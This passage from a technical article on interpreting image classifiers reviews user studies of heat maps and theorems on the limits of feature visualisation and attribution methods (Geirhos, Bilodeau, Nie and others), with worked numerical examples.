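Here x is the heat map, n its number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ the sum of its values and ‖x‖₂ its norm. A four-pixel map with values 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an H of 1. H falls to 0.59 for the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, and to 0 for four equal values. Across the six networks, H correlated at 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

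Some of this could come from the method. The same kind of heat map determines how focal a feature is, where a click should fall and which crops to compare with a description. If a feature is spread over a whole scene, a small crop may miss what the viewer correctly described. The agreement score avoids this problem because it compares only the descriptions, so its correlation is more convincing, even though it is lower.

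These results qualify the claim that position matters little, because position can help a person identify a feature even if it has no influence on the classification. For example, a viewer who doesn't know that a filter responds to floppy ears can learn this from where it responds. If nine photographs of dogs each have a small bright patch on an ear, the viewer can compare the patches and rule out the snout and the legs. If the bright area covers the whole dog in every photograph, the feature could be almost anything the dogs share.

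The fox experiment showed the limits of comparing highlighted places. Participants saw 15 photographs with heat maps and still couldn't predict the classifier's output. They had to find a subtle difference between similar parts, and a smaller highlight might not have revealed it.

It also doesn't seem to matter whether a network uses the places that people would look at, since this overlap didn't correlate significantly with any of the three scores. Scores were higher for networks whose features were more focal, and for networks that agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. With only six networks, the researchers couldn't separate these two effects, and they didn't vary how focal a feature was while keeping everything else the same.

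All six networks are transformers, where the active patch may be far from the evidence, though RISE maps avoid this by marking the evidence. Existing findings suggest that a convolutional network might still give a different result. For the convolutional networks among the nine they studied, Zimmermann and colleagues compared viewers' scores for each unit with how sharply its activations stood out from their surroundings in the feature map, and found weak correlations, between −0.24 and 0.14.

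One possible reason is that they tested single units instead of sparse-autoencoder directions. If a unit is polysemantic, comparing the small areas where it responds would only confuse the viewer. The two studies also gave viewers different tasks.

One group in the covering experiment saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, which is the closest thing to a direct test. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected the blur to help by drawing attention to that patch, but these viewers did no better than those who saw the same kind of photographs unblurred.

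## What can be proved about both kinds of explanation

Viewers struggle to predict a unit's ordinary responses from its feature images, partly for mathematical reasons, so better images alone can't remove the difficulty. Heat maps have similar limits. How much a reader can be sure of from either kind of explanation depends on what they already know about the network.

### Two units with the same feature images

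Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect feature visualisation, which finds the images with the highest and lowest activations and gives both values, f(max) and f(min). The reader may then use any rule to predict the unit's activation for other images.

One such rule is to guess the midpoint, (f(max) + f(min))/2, for every image. Its error is at most half the range between the extremes. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, some unit with the same extremes makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some image.

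Two functions of a single input are enough to show why. Suppose x measures how much fur a patch contains, from 0 for bare skin to 1 for a full coat:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A rule based only on the extremes must give the same prediction for both, and any prediction is at least 0.5 away from one of them. The reader can't even tell whether the activation for a half-furry patch is nearer the maximum or the minimum. (The function f₁ also has its minimum everywhere below 0.5, but a very slight slope there would remove the extra minima and hardly change the argument. The same is true of f₂ and its maximum.)

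Both functions are tiny neural networks, since f₁ is ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂ is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). They are also monotonic, meaning that more fur never lowers the activation. Knowing either of these facts about a unit is therefore not enough. These are the main results:

| What the reader knows about the unit | Guaranteed to predict its activation? | Guaranteed to tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
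|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises its error on some distribution of data | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
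| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An *affine* function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input its graph is a straight line, which two points determine. With two inputs between 0 and 1, consider

f(x₁, x₂) = c + (1 − c)x₁ − c·x₂

For every c between 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0). But the value at (1, 1) is 1 − c, so it can be anything between 0 and 1.

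Showing more examples doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and still differ near them, so the argument also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most.

They also built a working classifier whose feature images have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They combined a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D with a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image:

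B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph with F = 8 and D = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so the new unit A responds exactly as the feather unit does. During a search that starts from noise, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The search therefore produces an image of a doughnut. The team used this circuit to give every class in Inception-V1 the feature image of another class, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

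### The same attribution, but opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a similar limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness again means that the pixels' attributions Φ(j) add up to the change in output from the baseline, which can now be an average over many images X:

Σⱼ Φ(j) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

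A method is *linear* if, whenever the network's output is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel is added to a set of other pixels, and averages this over all possible sets.

Neither property ensures that an attribution predicts what will happen if a pixel changes. Take a single pixel with a value of 0.6 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(0.6) − f(0):

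| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 0.6 | Attribution | Output at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: x | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Q: 3x up to 0.3, then 1.2 − x | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| R: x up to 0.3, then 0.6 − x | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| S: the larger of x and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

P and Q have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel raises one output and lowers the other. R has zero attribution although its output depends on the pixel. P and S behave identically near 0.6 but have different attributions because they differ at the baseline. Linearity extends the example to a whole photograph, since a network can add up one such function per pixel.

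The theorem concerns a reader who uses attributions to decide between two possible behaviours near a photograph, such as a rising or a falling output. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising one behaviour the *sensitivity* and that of recognising the other the *specificity*. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin, with 0.5 for each, does just as well. The proof requires that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood and that the network can combine any local behaviour with linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

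The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For small enough changes, the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a pixel, but how small the changes must be depends on the network. Grad-CAM isn't complete either, because it deletes negative values. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, but that doesn't make it reliable.

Choosing another complete and linear method may not change the attributions much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements, which also include giving zero to features with no effect, tend to force methods towards similar attributions, and it therefore questions those requirements.

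### Heat maps that redraw the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a network with one layer of many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately redraws the photograph, whichever class it is supposed to explain. This explains why the method's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

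The method passes a filter's weights back to the pixels only if the filter responded to the patch and has a positive weight for the class. A filter responds if its dot product with the patch is positive, so the responding filters all point partly in the patch's direction. In other directions, random filters cancel out on average. For a patch y and filters w drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

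E[ w · 1(w · y > 0) ] = (σ/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where 1(w · y > 0) is 1 if the filter responds and 0 otherwise. The average is a rescaled copy of the patch.

Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and four filters respond to it, two with weights (0.8, 0.6) and two with (0.8, −0.6). In each pair, one filter has a class weight of 1 and the other −1. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with a class weight of 1, and their sum is (1.6, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The plain gradient adds all four filters, each multiplied by its class weight, and the sum is zero. In a large random network the filters don't cancel exactly, so the gradient map is noise.

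Small filters make redrawing easier because they have fewer weights to average. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a picture better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Deconvolution also redraws the picture, but only if the network uses max pooling, which records where the strong responses were.

In a trained VGG-16, the recovery is only partial because the learned filters block patches without edges or other familiar patterns. The guided maps still contain little information about the class. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat, the gradient map changed considerably but the guided map stayed almost the same.

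The theorem doesn't determine what guided backpropagation shows in every trained network. In Yona and Greenfeld's test with the espresso and the baboon, the untrained network's map was consistent with the theorem, but the trained network's map left out the baboon, so learned filters can block an entire irrelevant object. The argument that VGG-16's maps are nearly the same for all classes also relies on a large fully connected layer, which ResNets lack.

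### Are trained networks worst cases?

The theorems about extremes and attributions concern guarantees, which a single misleading function can disprove. Training might rarely produce such functions, given that the people Borowski and colleagues tested scored far above chance with synthesised images.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict their theorem. People's way of reading feature images may work for some units, but they can't know in advance which ones. The misleading functions are also very simple, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. Finding out how often training produces these functions would require knowing what kinds of network it tends to produce, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

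Their standard is also very demanding, because a rule fails if it is badly wrong about even one image. Someone who wants to know how a unit usually responds to photographs could accept a few large errors. The case for the curve detectors is largely unaffected, since it doesn't rest on the extremes alone.

The theory predicts that, among ordinary units, simpler ones should be easier to understand. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues compared people's scores for 84 units of Inception-V1 with how sharply the gradient turned during feature visualisation. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36. But another measure of linearity, based on the whole search, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the scores, so the evidence is weak.

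Bilodeau and colleagues also proved an average-case result for attribution, which doesn't depend on a carefully chosen function. In one example, f(x) = a·x² − x, and the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1. The slope and the attribution have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time if a follows a standard bell curve.

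They then tested trained networks, including convolutional classifiers for three collections of small images. They checked whether the attributions could be used to predict if brightening or darkening a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to random guessing on images, but they sometimes did much better on tabular data, such as credit records.

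The image results are strong evidence against interpreting the value of a single pixel. They are weaker evidence against ordinary heat maps, because a viewer usually looks at a whole region, and changing one pixel by up to 10% of its range rarely matters much. Heat maps can do better when the test is to cover a dog's face instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph often contain nearly the same information, so one network may rely on the left pixel and an equally accurate one on the right. A ranking faithful to each network must then change when someone retrains the classifier, even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

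### Using known structure

The negative results assume that the reader knows little about the function, so knowing more can restore a guarantee. The clearest case is a weighted sum, which is why attribution between adjacent layers and class activation mapping on the cells of the last layer are both exact.

Linearity can also make a feature image reliable. For a first-layer filter, the image of norm ρ that produces the highest activation is a scaled copy of the weights w, provided no other limit on pixel values rules it out. Before the ReLU, the highest and lowest activations are b + ρ‖w‖ and b − ρ‖w‖, where b is the filter's constant, so the reader can calculate b and ‖w‖ from them. From these values and the image, the reader can predict the filter's response to any patch. No such calculation is possible for a filter many layers deeper.

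*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses the linear step at the end of a network to find a smallest set of hidden features that guarantees the classification. As long as these features keep their values, the predicted class must win, whatever the others do. Take the toy network with filters for ears, fur and wheels, and suppose that every pooled value must lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting the "lorry" weights from the "Labrador" weights gives

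S(Labrador) − S(lorry) = 1.7 · ears + 0.9 · fur − 2.8 · wheels

If ears is 1 and wheels is 0, the difference is at least 1.7 for any amount of fur, so these two values guarantee "Labrador". Ears alone would not guarantee it, because wheels could rise to 1 and make the difference negative. The guarantee concerns which filters fired, and the pooled values needn't show where they fired. The guarantee also requires bounded activations. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so for them the method can give only a weaker, statistical guarantee based on samples.

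Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some ways the model could classify other inputs that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. They prove that gradient explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if its gradients and curvature are small enough.

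For example, suppose an output is 0.2 and its slope in some direction is 1. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the output 0.1 further in that direction must be between 0.295 and 0.305. Without such a limit, the function could turn immediately after the point where the gradient is measured. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave images to future work, but they note that networks trained to resist small changes in the input often have gradient maps that people find easier to interpret.

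### Asking a narrower question

A guarantee is also easier to get for a specific question than for "what does this unit do?" *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) studies how well a named concept matches a unit's responses. It proves a limit on how far the match measured on a sample can exceed the true match, provided the list of concepts is finite and the photographs are independent random samples.

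A standard bound shows how this can work. If the match is the share of photographs on which the unit and the concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the measured share exceeds the true one by no more than

√( ln(m/δ) / (2n) )

for every one of m concepts, where n is the number of photographs. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.2 percentage points. The sample includes ordinary responses as well as extremes, so the theorem about extremes doesn't apply. But the bound can't separate a cause from its usual companions, such as a bird from its branch.

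*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) addresses only whether SHAP can show that a function does not need a feature. A feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real input and still affect the output, because SHAP also evaluates unrealistic combinations of features, where the function's behaviour can hide the effect. Shuffling each feature separately across the dataset before computing the values fixes this. If a feature's SHAP value is then zero for every possible combination, the function does not need it. A small average value limits how much removing the feature can affect the output.

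This works less well for photographs. An image whose pixels each come from a different photograph is close to noise, so an effect could be small on average over such images but large on real photographs.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use samples to certify how stable an attribution is. Their procedure works with any attribution method and any classifier, and they tested it on images and text. A stable attribution may still give the wrong reason for the classifier's decision.

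### Querying the network directly

The most direct approach is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate L. Suppose that changing a pixel somewhere within a range of width d would raise the output by ε. If that point isn't too close to the end of the range, the output must also be raised over a stretch of width 2ε/L around it. The chance that n random trials all miss this stretch is

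(1 − 2ε/(Ld))ⁿ

With L = 1, d = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials are enough to find the effect more than 90% of the time. But if the effect depends on a particular combination of p pixels, the chance per trial falls to 0.4 to the power of p. Finding the effect then takes about 20,000 trials for ten pixels and about 200 million for twenty. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method of choosing the trials can do much better in the worst case.

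Searching every combination for a possible effect takes a lot of computation. Testing one specific change, such as the copyright tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted onto the Ferrari image, takes only two runs of the classifier, one before the edit and one after.
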